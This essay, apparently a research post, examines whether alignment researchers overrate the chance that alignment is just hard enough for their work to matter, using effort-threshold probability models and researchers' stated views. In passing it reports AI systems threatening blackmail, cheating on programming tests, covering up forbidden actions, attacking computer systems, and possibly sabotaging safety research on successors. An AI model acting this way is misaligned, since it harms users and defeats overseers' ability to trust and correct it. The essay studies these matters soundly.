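# Are alignment researchers biased toward believing the problem is exactly as hard as makes their work matter?

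## Alignment difficulty and when extra work makes a difference

AI alignment is the unsolved problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the leading companies have yet to find a clear method for training systems to do this. Small-scale failures already occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, expose and ruin them, which no one had intended. The same report says it is unclear whether existing research directions will be enough as systems grow more capable.

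How much an alignment researcher's work matters depends on how hard the problem is. More research adds little if the problem is easy, because AI developers will solve it in the ordinary course of business, or if it is hopeless. It matters most between those extremes, where somewhat more work could change the outcome. Researchers therefore have a possible motive for believing that the difficulty is in that range, and some people suspect that they believe it more firmly than the evidence justifies. Examining that suspicion requires explaining what "difficulty" means and how a belief about difficulty leads to the claim that one's own work makes a difference.

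### Difficulty as an amount of work

The simplest account treats difficulty as a quantity of work, D, the total number of researcher-years needed to align advanced AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, uses nearly the same definition and points out that much depends on what "well enough" means. It could mean that a method has to keep working however intelligent the system becomes, or, less strictly, that it only has to work on systems capable enough to reduce the remaining danger themselves, for instance by doing alignment research. Two people who agree about every technical fact may give very different values for D if they have different standards in mind.

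The available effort, x, is all the work, past and future, that people will actually do before they need the solution. Alignment succeeds if x reaches D and fails otherwise. A shorter deadline reduces x but doesn't change D.

Neither number is known. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Even past work is hard to count. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) pools rough estimates from AI chatbots to get a range of 3,600 to 27,000 person-years since 2001, with a middle value of about 10,000. The future part of x is even harder to count, since humans no longer do all the research. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday. That figure covers all kinds of research,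 and the share that counts toward alignment is unknown.

### Olah's spectrum

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted a graph that people in the field still use to discuss this uncertainty. Its horizontal axis runs from trivial through steam engine, Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible. (P versus NP is the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) The graph shows how plausible people with different outlooks find each level. Olah did not base it on measurements, and Martin, who built a more detailed scale based on it, calls the original thread quite informal.

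In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who leads alignment work at Anthropic, applies the difficulty scale. If alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that developers can easily detect, he argues, we live in the trivial or steam-engine world and he expects success. But he thinks the Apollo level is still very possible because the hard parts have hardly come up yet. He says people can still read what current systems do and judge whether it is acceptable, but will lose that check once the systems surpass them. He is somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP level, though he does not rule out something close to it.

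Hubinger sorts the levels by what kind of problem alignment turns out to be. Others take the labels to mean total effort, which can lead to different conclusions. Dickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, uses Hubinger's reading and is pessimistic even about the steam engine level. The first steam-powered vehicle, in 1769, had no brakes, since no earlier steam device had needed any. Its builder could recover from the mistake, but the builders of a superintelligent system might not be able to. One reader objected that "steam engine" refers only to how much work the problem takes, regardless of how people spend that effort. Another objected that having to get a problem right the first time makes it harder than building a steam engine.

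*How hard a problem is alignment* tries to settle the matter with numbers. Its estimates, again rough ones from chatbots, are 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for two centuries of work on steam-engine safety, and about 3.5 million for all the rocketry that led up to and through Apollo. For P versus NP the figure is 6,000 to 60,000, which rests on an admittedly arbitrary guess about how much of the job mathematicians have done so far. I would not lean on any of these figures individually, but

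 their order is telling: measured by effort alone, P versus NP sits next to the steam engine and about a hundredfold below Apollo. Beyond Apollo, Olah's axis tracks whether the problem needs a new idea that money and staff cannot simply buy.

An effort scale can account for part of this. If alignment needs a rare theoretical insight, then only work that could lead to the insight counts toward x, and x may be a small fraction of what one would estimate from the field's headcount. If alignment is impossible, D has no finite value. Person-years also differ in how much they achieve. A reader of *How hard a problem is alignment* remarked that a year of research now achieves more than a year in the 1800s, and the author agreed.

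### The value of one more unit of work

Nobody knows D, so a person can only assign probabilities to its possible values. F(x) is the person's probability that D is no greater than x, which is also their probability that the available effort will be enough.

Now add a small amount of work, Δ. There are three cases. If D is below x, the world would have succeeded anyway. If D is above x + Δ, the world still fails. The extra work changes the outcome only if D falls in the gap between x and x + Δ, and the probability of that is

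F(x + Δ) − F(x) ≈ f(x) · Δ

where f is the probability density of D, the slope of F. Multiply by the value of success and the result is the expected value of the extra work. With the value of success held fixed, the marginal value of work is proportional to f(x): the density of a person's beliefs about difficulty at the point where available effort runs out.

F(x), the probability that x amount of work is enough to solve alignment, is easy to confuse with f(x), the rate at which more work raises that probability. Someone who thinks alignment is 50 percent likely to be trivial and 50 percent likely to be impossible gives it a 50 percent chance of being solved, but should expect nothing from additional research. A person's stated probability of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of how much difference they think their work makes.

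*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* derives the same result and applies it to alignment. If D might lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, most of the probability falls outside the range where a determined push would make the difference. The essay warns against the tempting mistake of treating a best guess as certain. Someone who does this, and whose best guess is that the world will fall a little short without the push, will conclude that nearly all the value of solving the problem depends on the push. The essay concedes that hardly anyone makes the mistake so explicitly. It recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that one's work will probably not decide the outcome but may still be well worth doing because the stakes are so large.

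### Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, proposed what f should look like for someone who knows very little about the difficulty of a one-off problem, such as nuclear fusion or an unproved conjecture. He assumes that D units of resources solve the problem completely and anything less achieves nothing. He roughly defines a person as ignorant of D's order of magnitude if there is no tenfold range, from X to 10X, to which they give more than about 30 percent probability.

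Such a person's beliefs, drawn on a logarithmic scale (where each step multiplies the effort by the same factor), should form a broad, smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat box between a lowest plausible difficulty a and a highest plausible difficulty b. The chance of success with effort x inside the box is then the share of the box that x has covered:

F(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a)

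Doubling x adds ln 2 / ln(b/a) wherever in the box one starts, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 helps as much as going from a million to two million. Returns are therefore logarithmic. One extra researcher-year adds about 1/(x · ln(b/a)), so its value halves when x doubles. A wider box also lowers the value of each doubling.

The result does not depend much on the box. Cotton-Barratt also considers a person who has no information about scale and learns only that the work so far has not solved the problem. This gives a different curve, the Pareto distribution, but the marginal value is again proportional to 1/x. He shows a similar pattern for whole research fields. If a field contains about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and researchers take the easiest first, each doubling of resources yields roughly equal benefits.

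Logarithmic returns also limit how much problems can differ in tractability. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, uses a baseline in which each doubling of resources adds 10 percentage points to the chance of solving a problem. One doubling would all but solve a problem ten times more tractable, and such problems are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need a thousandfold increase in resources for a 10 percent chance of being solved, and Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are more tractable than that.

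There are two exceptions to this pattern. First, the problem may be impossible, so Cotton-Barratt, answering a reader, says to multiply the value of the work by the probability that the problem can be solved at all. Second, we may have real knowledge about D. If a slow but dependable method takes 100,000 units, for example, our probability distribution for D should peak near 100,000, and extra work becomes very valuable as the total approaches that peak. Believing that a final push could solve alignment means assuming a similar peak just ahead. That belief may be correct, but it needs evidence of this kind, because ignorance alone doesn't produce a peak.

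### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that before any work begins, a researcher thinks solving alignment will take between 10³ and 10⁹ researcher-years, and spreads her credence evenly over those six orders of magnitude. She expects 10⁴ researcher-years of effort to be available. That covers one of the six orders of magnitude, so she gives alignment a 1 in 6 chance of being solved. Doubling the effort would cover another 0.3 of an order of magnitude and raise the chance by 0.3/6, or about 5 percentage points.

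A colleague expects the problem to take the same effort but puts half of his credence in the order of magnitude centred on that estimate, from about 3,200 to 32,000 researcher-years. He spreads the rest evenly over the remaining range. For him, the doubling adds 0.3 × 0.5, or about 15 percentage points. A third person splits her credence between "below 10³" and "above 10⁹".

| Belief about D | Chance of success at x = 10⁴ | Gain from doubling x | Gain from one more researcher-year |
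|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 10³ to 10⁹ | 17% | 5 points | 7 in a million |
| Half within 3,200 to 32,000, rest even | 30% | 15 points | 22 in a million |
| Half below 10³, half above 10⁹ | 50% | none | none |

The first two disagree threefold about the value of the same work only because their beliefs have different shapes. The colleague also fails Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance, since he gives 50 percent to one tenfold range and so claims to know something about the size of the problem. A smooth curve that just passes the test, at 30 percent per order of magnitude, would give about 9 percentage points per doubling.

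Past failure widens the gap. If the first 10⁴ researcher-years have passed without a solution, and people would have recognised one, everyone must rule out values of D below 10⁴ and scale up the rest. The next doubling is then worth 6 points to the first researcher and more than 21 to her colleague. Doubt about x narrows the gap. If the colleague thinks the available effort could equally well be anywhere from 10³ to 10⁵, his 15 points drop to about 9, while her 5 stay the same. He can expect a lot from extra work only if he is fairly sure both how hard alignment is and how much everyone else will do.

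*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* acknowledges that real alignment work departs from the model, since partial solutions may have some value and nobody's beliefs are exactly flat. Partial value would give extra work some worth even far from the threshold. A high estimate of one's marginal value can also reflect a small field rather than bias, because at a tenth of the effort the first researcher's extra year would be worth ten times as much. But for a given x and given stakes, the threshold model makes such an estimate the same belief as a high density near x. Anyone who rates somewhat more work highly has therefore already put a good deal of probability on an intermediate zone, the difficulties close enough to x for that work to turn failure into success.

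## What the suspected bias is, and how stated views fit the work of those who hold them

The suspicion is that alignment researchers put more probability on this intermediate zone than they should. Testing that against their stated views requires a definition of the bias strict enough to exclude ordinary optimism and vanity.

### The definition

An agenda is a line of work with its own account of how it helps, such as interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, or campaigning for a pause in AI development. For a person working on an agenda, let x be the effort that will go into it, and D the amount of that kind of work that would be enough. Let f be the probability density of the person's beliefs about D, and g the density that a careful reader with nothing at stake would reach from the same evidence. The suspected bias is a tendency for f(x) to be higher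 than g(x), which means the person gives more probability than the careful reader would to D being close to x.

In practice extra work comes in lumps. If Δ is the extra work the agenda could realistically attract, the biased person overestimates

P(x < D ≤ x + Δ),

the probability of the whole intermediate zone.

The bias has to be defined as a tendency because everyone's estimate is somewhat wrong, and some honest errors will be too high. A bias exists only if people who do the same kind of work tend to err in the same direction. The awkward part of the definition is g, because there is so little evidence about D that careful readers with nothing at stake would disagree, and a researcher's estimate can be well above one such reader's and below another's.

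The definition leaves open where the extra probability comes from. A biased researcher will sound too alarmed if the evidence suggests that alignment is easy, and too hopeful if it suggests that alignment is hopeless. Critics could therefore accuse her of scaremongering or of wishful thinking, depending on what they believe about D.

### Errors that look similar

Some invented figures show how this bias differs from similar biases. Suppose the evidence supports a 40 percent chance that the work that will happen anyway is enough, a 10 percent chance that extra work would decide the outcome, and a 50 percent chance that alignment is out of reach even with the extra work. Suppose also that each researcher would do a thousandth of the extra work, and that the 10 percent is spread evenly over the range of difficulty where extra work would decide the outcome.

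| | Enough work already | Extra work decides | Out of reach | Chance that one's own work decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence supports | 40% | 10% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Optimist | 60% | 10% | 30% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pessimist | 20% | 10% | 70% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Self-important researcher | 40% | 10% | 50% | 10 in 10,000 |
| Researcher with the suspected bias | 30% | 30% | 40% | 3 in 10,000 |

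The optimist and the pessimist are wrong about how things will probably turn out, but right about how much depends on extra work. The self-important researcher is right about alignment but overestimates her share of the extra work, expecting to do a hundredth of it when she will do a thousandth. Only the last researcher has put too much probability in the zone.

Optimism and the suspected bias won't separate this neatly in real people. If a person's beliefs form a smooth hump, more optimism shifts the whole hump toward the easy end and changes its height at x. If a researcher's evidence puts the peak far beyond x, some optimism is enough to bring it close to x, so in her case the suspected bias takes the form of optimism.

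A better-known related idea is suspicious convergence. Lewis (2016), in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor answers that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. This would be quite a coincidence, even if the two aims are correlated to some extent. People who push hard for one aim usually sacrifice some of the other. There are also many other good options, and one of them will probably do more for welfare than the opera. The coincidence is less surprising when there are few options, when the two aims correlate strongly, or when a few options are far better than the rest.

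Oliver's mistake is about a ranking, whereas the suspected bias is about a probability. The two can overlap, but each can occur without the other. An interpretability researcher who loved the subject before she heard of AI risk, and who now thinks it is also the best way to prevent a catastrophe, is in Oliver's position. But she could have reached that conclusion without any view about how hard alignment is, for example by deciding that too few other people do interpretability or that she is unusually good at it. Conversely, someone may enter alignment without any liking for the work, purely because they estimated it would do the most good, and after ten years in the job overestimate the probability that the problem's difficulty falls in the zone.

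Lewis looked for cases where someone changed their mind about something important but kept doing exactly what they did before, for new reasons. He admitted that he had argued this way himself for global poverty charities. He had no good examples from causes concerned with the far future, and thought that either his own bias or a selection effect probably explained why.

He also takes up Oliver's best reply, which is that people inside the opera know more about it. One can test this by checking whether insiders do better on related questions, such as predicting where expert opinion will move, and whether the better thinkers tend to drift away from the view. One can also compare people who encountered the opera before they thought about welfare with people who thought about welfare first. If the order makes a difference, at least one group is probably biased. Each of these checks can be applied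 to alignment by replacing "the opera" with an agenda.

### Each agenda has its own zone

The convenient belief for an alignment researcher is that the problem is hard but solvable. For someone campaigning for a pause, it is that the problem is too hard for researchers to solve in the time left, but that policy could change the outcome. A pause gives researchers more time, so the total work they do (x) grows while the work required (D) stays the same. If the field does 1,000 researcher-years of work a year and would otherwise have done 10,000 in total, a ten-year pause doubles x, and the pause decides the outcome if D is between 10,000 and 20,000. A permanent halt would help at any difficulty above 10,000, even if alignment is impossible. For people who want a permanent halt, the convenient belief is therefore about politics, namely that governments will not halt AI by themselves but might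 do so after somewhat more campaigning.

Dickens holds a view of this type. He is pessimistic about even the steam-engine level, but only on the assumption that governments and AI developers don't take the risk more seriously. A developer that knew how to align a superintelligent system might still skip the work for fear that a competitor would build one first. Even if alignment is easy and the methods work on much more capable systems, he puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at roughly 10 percent. If he is right, much of the danger remains whatever technical researchers achieve, and political work could remove some of it. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, holds a similar view in Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*. He thinks companies could build safe AI but won't without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer.

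Theorists' work matters most at yet another level of difficulty. *How hard a problem is alignment* says that to put alignment at the P versus NP level, it helps to believe that most current work will not carry over to superintelligent systems, and that success needs some abstract advance that only a few people are working on, such as a better decision theory, "or pick your favorite". A decision theorist who believes both has reason to regard her small field as decisive and nearly everyone else's work as irrelevant. Its author considers the idea that one special thing will save us closer to wishful thinking than to a sober assessment. He is just as suspicious of anyone who calls alignment trivial, and wonders whether such people have a financial motive.

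If every group overestimated the chance that the problem is about as hard as its own methods can handle, each group's estimates would cluster around that level, and the groups would disagree with one another. A survey that pooled everyone's answers could then show a wide spread of opinion that looked like humility, and the bias would be missed.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic, which sells AI and also does alignment research, gives the clearest published statement of why intermediate difficulty matters in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The document divides the possible difficulty of making AI safe into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, methods that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly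 more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic says that safety research is most likely to have "an outsized impact" in intermediate scenarios. Taken alone, this is a claim about the marginal value of research in those scenarios, not about how likely they are. In the same document, Anthropic assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and describes a wide range of them as plausible.

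It also divides the intermediate scenarios by which research is most likely to help. In "medium-easy" scenarios, the company expects to make progress by improving existing training methods, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model against written principles. In "medium-hard" ones, the approach it considers most promising is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the mechanisms inside a model. So even within one company, different beliefs about the problem's difficulty would be convenient for the teams working on each approach.

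After arguing in the document that AI will probably advance very fast, Anthropic adds that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". It makes no such remark about its views on how hard alignment is.

When the company posted a summary on an AI safety forum, a reader asked how likely it thought each scenario was. An Anthropic researcher declined to give an official answer but said that staff views varied widely and averaged out to something like a uniform prior, or equal probability for every possibility, because there was very little evidence either way. The researcher said that many of the forum's regulars, by contrast, seemed to put most of their probability on the pessimistic scenario, and added that even a 33 percent chance of that scenario would be terrifying.

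Whether a third is too much probability to put on the intermediate scenario depends on how wide the scenario is. If it runs from steam-engine safety to Apollo, about two orders of magnitude on the chatbot estimates given earlier, a third comes to roughly 17 percent per tenfold range. That is well below the 30 percent that Cotton-Barratt allows someone ignorant of a problem's scale. If the scenario covers a single order of magnitude, a third is slightly above his limit. Neither figure looks like the estimate of someone insisting that the answer is just within reach.

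"Uniform" is less neutral than it sounds, though, because the result depends on how one divides the scale. Giving three scenarios equal probability puts a third of it in the middle. Splitting the middle scenario into medium-easy and medium-hard, and giving all four equal probability, puts half there without any new evidence.

The researcher added that the company's research was then "in some ways more invested in optimistic scenarios", because progress came most easily there. One might think, the researcher suggested, that such work raises the chance of a good outcome from 20 percent to 30 percent, but the reply did not specify how much work that would take. At 17 percent per tenfold range, a gain of 10 points takes about 0.6 of an order of magnitude, or four times the effort. The example is unremarkable as a claim about what the whole field could achieve by quadrupling its work, but applying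 it to one team's next few projects would require a far more concentrated belief about D.

The reply shows that the range of difficulty where more work matters need not be in the middle of the scale. In 2023 the field had done little work, so additional effort was most likely to matter if alignment was fairly easy. The researcher quoted a colleague's description of trying the dumbest method first, which was prompting, then the second dumbest, which was fine-tuning, and so on. As work accumulates, the range where more work matters moves toward greater difficulty. The company also expected to learn where the easy methods fail by trying them, since in many pessimistic scenarios they seem to work at first and then fail in subtle ways.

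One critic in the thread wrote that a uniform prior could charitably mean the company takes every viewpoint seriously, or uncharitably that it leaves "enough free parameters and wiggle room" to conclude that scaling up AI models is good whatever anyone says against it. If scaling looks reckless in a pessimistic scenario, the company can point to the optimistic one, where scaling is fine. Even in the pessimistic scenario, it plans to keep building advanced models so that it can sound the alarm, but it doesn't say much about how that would work. Another commenter thought a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario was a lot to be accelerating toward.

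The critic's complaint is that Anthropic has found a use for its work at every difficulty, so no belief about D could count against that work. This differs from the suspected bias, which is putting too much probability on middling difficulty. Anthropic has an answer, since gathering evidence about which scenario we are in is useful in all of them. But it has to show that its work is useful in each scenario separately, and the critic is right that it argued least for the pessimistic one. That scenario also matters most for whether Anthropic should be building frontier models at all.

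Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the fit between view and work more bluntly than Anthropic does. He writes that Anthropic is great if one thinks the problems are difficult "but within the range of what Anthropic's approaches can solve", and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. He is explaining what a favourable verdict on the company depends on, and does not accuse its staff of bending their beliefs to get one.

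### What individual researchers say

Hubinger, of Anthropic, says in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that his view is close to the curve labelled "Anthropic" on Olah's graph. His reasons for taking the Apollo level seriously are more specific than a general feeling that the problem is hard. At the start of 2024 he had listed three ways in which a model might become misaligned and given each a probability of being catastrophic:

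- 5 to 10 percent for misalignment that arises when a model merely learns to predict text.
- 10 to 15 percent for later training that accidentally selects a misaligned "persona", one of the characters a model can play.
- 20 to 25 percent for training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, which rewards a system for gathering resources and power.

By November 2025 he had cut the figure for text prediction to between 1 and 5 percent. He still worried most about training on long tasks, which he thought the field had barely encountered.

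Hubinger's views fit his work closely. He wants to study the long-task problem next, using "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they can test remedies on them. He thinks this is probably just now becoming possible. So the danger he considers most likely is also one that his preferred method is about to be able to handle. He also argues that people cannot leave the hard parts to AI systems that do alignment research, because someone has to align those systems too and there may be too little time left at the end. If he were wrong about that, an extra year of human research now would be worth much less.

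None of this shows that Hubinger is mistaken. He did lower one of his estimates when the evidence went against it, although it was the one he had cared about least. His more recent statements are also hardly comforting to his employer, Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to get one. But someone who gives that much weight to his own field failing can still put plenty of probability on the range of difficulty where his work matters most.

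Jan Leike, who was leading Anthropic's alignment science team when he spoke to Transformer, also places the problem's difficulty somewhere between easy and hopeless. He is encouraged that developers can improve their safeguards step by step with each new model. But he says the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models are not yet really superhuman, and adds, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." These beliefs are very convenient for someone who runs an alignment team, but neither is clearly wrong. Models in early 2026 were not broadly superhuman, and solvable problems do go unsolved when people stop working on them.

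Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, comes closest to stating a belief about marginal value directly. He has written that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent given political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. In the threshold model, elastic risk means there is a large chance that the effort required lies between what is now planned and what the world could make.

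That does not have to mean a peak just beyond x. In the earlier worked example, a researcher who spread her credence evenly over six orders of magnitude would expect a hundredfold increase in effort to raise the chance of success by 33 percentage points, with only 5 of those coming from the first doubling. Greenblatt is talking about a world that tries very hard, which is a much larger change than one more laboratory or grant. On his view, the politicians who could bring about that change matter at least as much as the researchers.

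*How hard a problem is alignment* gives an estimate that fits its author's work even more closely. He counts himself as part of the field and guesses that researchers have done 10 to 20 percent of the work. They have put in about 10,000 person-years so far, so D would be 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. He expects the field to miss its deadline at its present rate of growth, so he proposes more than doubling that rate and, if possible, gaining more time. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns about this pattern, in which the best guess puts success just out of reach and an extra push would close the gap. However, he cannot rule out the Apollo level or a missing theoretical advance, and the value of the push depends on how wide those doubts are.

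Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to place its hopes in mathematical approaches such as decision theory. As the same author describes it, MIRI now seems to put less effort into those and more into persuading people to pause AI, to allow time to solve the problem. The suspected bias should have kept MIRI believing that its mathematics was nearly good enough, but MIRI stopped believing that. Yet its present view, that research cannot succeed in time but a pause could allow it to, is what a campaigning organisation needs to believe. The order of events favours an explanation other than bias. If MIRI lost hope in the research before it took up campaigning, the campaigning cannot have caused the loss of hope, though it may now make the pessimism harder to give up.

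### Why a good fit is weak evidence

All these people hold views that make their work look worthwhile. That alone does not show bias, because people should choose work that suits their beliefs. A researcher who concluded that alignment was trivial or impossible would have good reason to do something else, so those who remain would mostly think it is neither.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 90 percent of unbiased researchers hold views that fit their work, because they chose the work based on those views, and that 95 percent of biased researchers do. Learning that a researcher's views fit her work should then multiply the odds that she is biased by 95/90, or about 1.06. Quotations from twenty researchers whose views fit would still be weak evidence of bias, especially if someone picked the quotations because they fit.

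A researcher's view is more informative when it makes her own work look pointless. On the same numbers, she has a 5 percent chance of holding such a view if she is biased and a 10 percent chance if she isn't, so hearing it halves the odds of bias. The most useful public statements to study are therefore those that are inconvenient for the people who make them.

### Cases that fit badly

Some researchers have left the field because they think current methods will be enough, while others have stayed in the industry but say that it should stop. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November 2026 Axios article based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. According to the article, researchers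 had not found technical ways to control the most advanced models, which had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders believed the problem was fixable, but others were not convinced and said that companies should stop training new models entirely.

Laboratory employees who want training to stop hold a view that the suspected bias would not lead them to. If they are right, their employers don't have time to do enough safety work, and their own work on new models may be doing harm. They would also presumably lose money if their companies stopped training.

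Still, the report is weaker evidence than it first appears. It is not a survey, and it doesn't give the proportion of employees who hold each view or how many of them do alignment research. An engineer who trains models and thinks alignment is out of reach has no alignment agenda to protect. An alignment researcher who says "stop training" can mean "give my field more time", and could still think the field would succeed if it had that time. In a September 2026 remark that Mills also quotes, Hubinger said development is becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". He was complaining that x is too small, and did not claim that D had grown.

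The companies' replies were closer to the middle. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, has said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If this is true, it counts against the idea that people grow more confident of success as they invest more of their lives in it, but not against the suspected bias, since someone may worry precisely because she thinks the outcome depends on the next few years of work. Axios notes that critics suspect a different motive, accusing both companies of hyping the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as incumbents. Companies with that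 motive would sound alarmed however hard the problem was.

The interpretability researchers provide a better test, because they have judged their own agenda. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them down into components that people can interpret and describing how the components produce behaviour. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods for translating a model's internal activity into text were working better. A biased team would have gone on believing that a full explanation needed only somewhat more work.

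Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can attack directly and measure progress on. So two leading interpretability teams have publicly given up or scaled back the aim that had defined their work.

Lindsey argues that interpretability has become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. The team also needs to investigate why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These are good reasons, and the incidents were real. But the team has moved from a goal that looked too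 far off to goals that look reachable within 18 months, so its new work is again of intermediate difficulty. The case counts against the bias if the agenda is taken to be full explanation, which the team scaled back, but not if it is taken to be interpretability in general, which the team did not scale back.

Other specialists have recently become more hopeful about the goal that these teams turned away from. One is Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, who wrote *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Much of the field, including Cammarata, had accepted that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, as in the famous case of an image model's neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If such packing is arbitrary, researchers must untangle a network before they can study it. Cammarata now thinks the field misread the evidence, and that ordinary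 design flaws in an early model, made worse by weak tools, explain most of the mixing. Ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, make 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

That conclusion is convenient for somebody at an interpretability company, but other people can check it neuron by neuron, unlike most estimates of D.

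## How self-selection alone fills the field with intermediate estimates

People who estimate D without such a check will make large errors, some too high and some too low. If the people at both extremes work on something else, most of those left in the field will hold intermediate estimates, even if everyone reasoned honestly and nobody wanted a particular answer.

### Entry, hiring and funding

Students with extreme views of how hard alignment is don't become alignment researchers. Those who expect AI companies to solve it as a routine part of product development have little reason to choose the field over a better-paid job, and those who think no amount of research could succeed in time may prefer to campaign or to enjoy the years that are left.

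Employers filter people too. When MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would take priority over research, a reader wondered whether its staff could make the change, since MIRI may have hired them partly for their "optimism about solving alignment". This was a guess, but it is plausible for any research employer, because a candidate who says at interview that the work is unnecessary or doomed probably won't get the job.

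Funding can have a similar effect even if funders never ask what applicants believe. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argues that selection favours people who do easy things, whether or not those are the right things to do, and allows that they might be. He imagines two newcomers on a training programme or a short grant. One picks a problem that yields results within months and has something to show when the money runs out. The other thinks the real difficulty lies elsewhere, spends the grant on that, and may have nothing. One reply to Wentworth put more of the blame on AI companies, which hire strong engineers who make quick progress on well-defined problems without having to ask whether those problems matter for superintelligence. Either way, the people who stay have mostly seen themselves make progress on alignment, which will tend to lower their estimates of D.

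### Leaving because alignment looks easy

Adrià Garriga-Alonso used to think that existing alignment methods were a start but might leave hidden goals in place, which would surface as systems became more capable. While at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, he wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Adrià Garriga Alonso* that humanity would probably lose control of its future if nothing changed. In December 2025 he quit his safety job because, he told Transformer, there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

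He argues from how real models behave. On the classic account of AI risk, training a system hard on an imperfect measure of what people want should give it goals that people don't share. He argues that developers have trained models harder and harder, and the models have mostly become better at doing what the developers intend. In one experiment he discusses, a simulated trading agent traded on inside information under pressure from its managers. To him this looks like a subordinate guessing what the bosses want. The agent almost never did it when instructions strongly discouraged it, and did it nearly 100 percent of the time when instructions encouraged it. He adds that models write out their reasoning and aren't skilled enough to hide a plot there, yet he knew of none that had planned to take over the world.

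He also expects developers to get many attempts. Training is expensive and progress has been smooth, so no single new model will be so far ahead of the others that developers couldn't recover from its failure. Each aligned model can help supervise an only slightly more capable successor, and developers can keep repeating that step.

Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment takes some effort. He told Hubinger that Anthropic's researchers should carry on and that things would go very badly if everyone quit, but that the rest of the field should do something else. In the threshold model, he believes D is well above zero but below x, so existing work is essential and extra work adds little.

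Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment was working for current models. He expects the problem to get substantially harder, partly because a misaligned model could sabotage safety research on its successor and pass on its own goals without needing to seize power itself. The two men disagreed about future systems, and Hubinger, who had the higher estimate of D, stayed in the field.

Other readers offered counterexamples. One pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35 percent of the time even when it was told not to. Garriga-Alonso had said he was not fully certain, and he conceded in the discussion that alignment might be hard if developers had to fix every such failure separately. Models' later attacks on real computer systems weaken the part of his argument that relies on their good behaviour. But whether or not he was right, his departure raised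 the average estimate of difficulty among those who stayed.

### Leaving because alignment looks hopeless

MIRI moved away from research for the opposite reason, after losing hope in its own work. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led it, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI turned to policy only in 2023, after its hope of a technical solution had fallen further and the public had proved more receptive to warnings than it expected.

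MIRI's exit was partial. It kept some research going, and one staff member, Lisa Thiergart, said she wanted research to remain a substantial focus. A reader objected that only about 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that nobody could succeed. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* also rejects the view that technical progress is hopeless, because people have often dramatically underestimated the growth of scientific knowledge. If these critics are right, MIRI overestimated D, and an honest error led some of the most pessimistic researchers to put their effort elsewhere.

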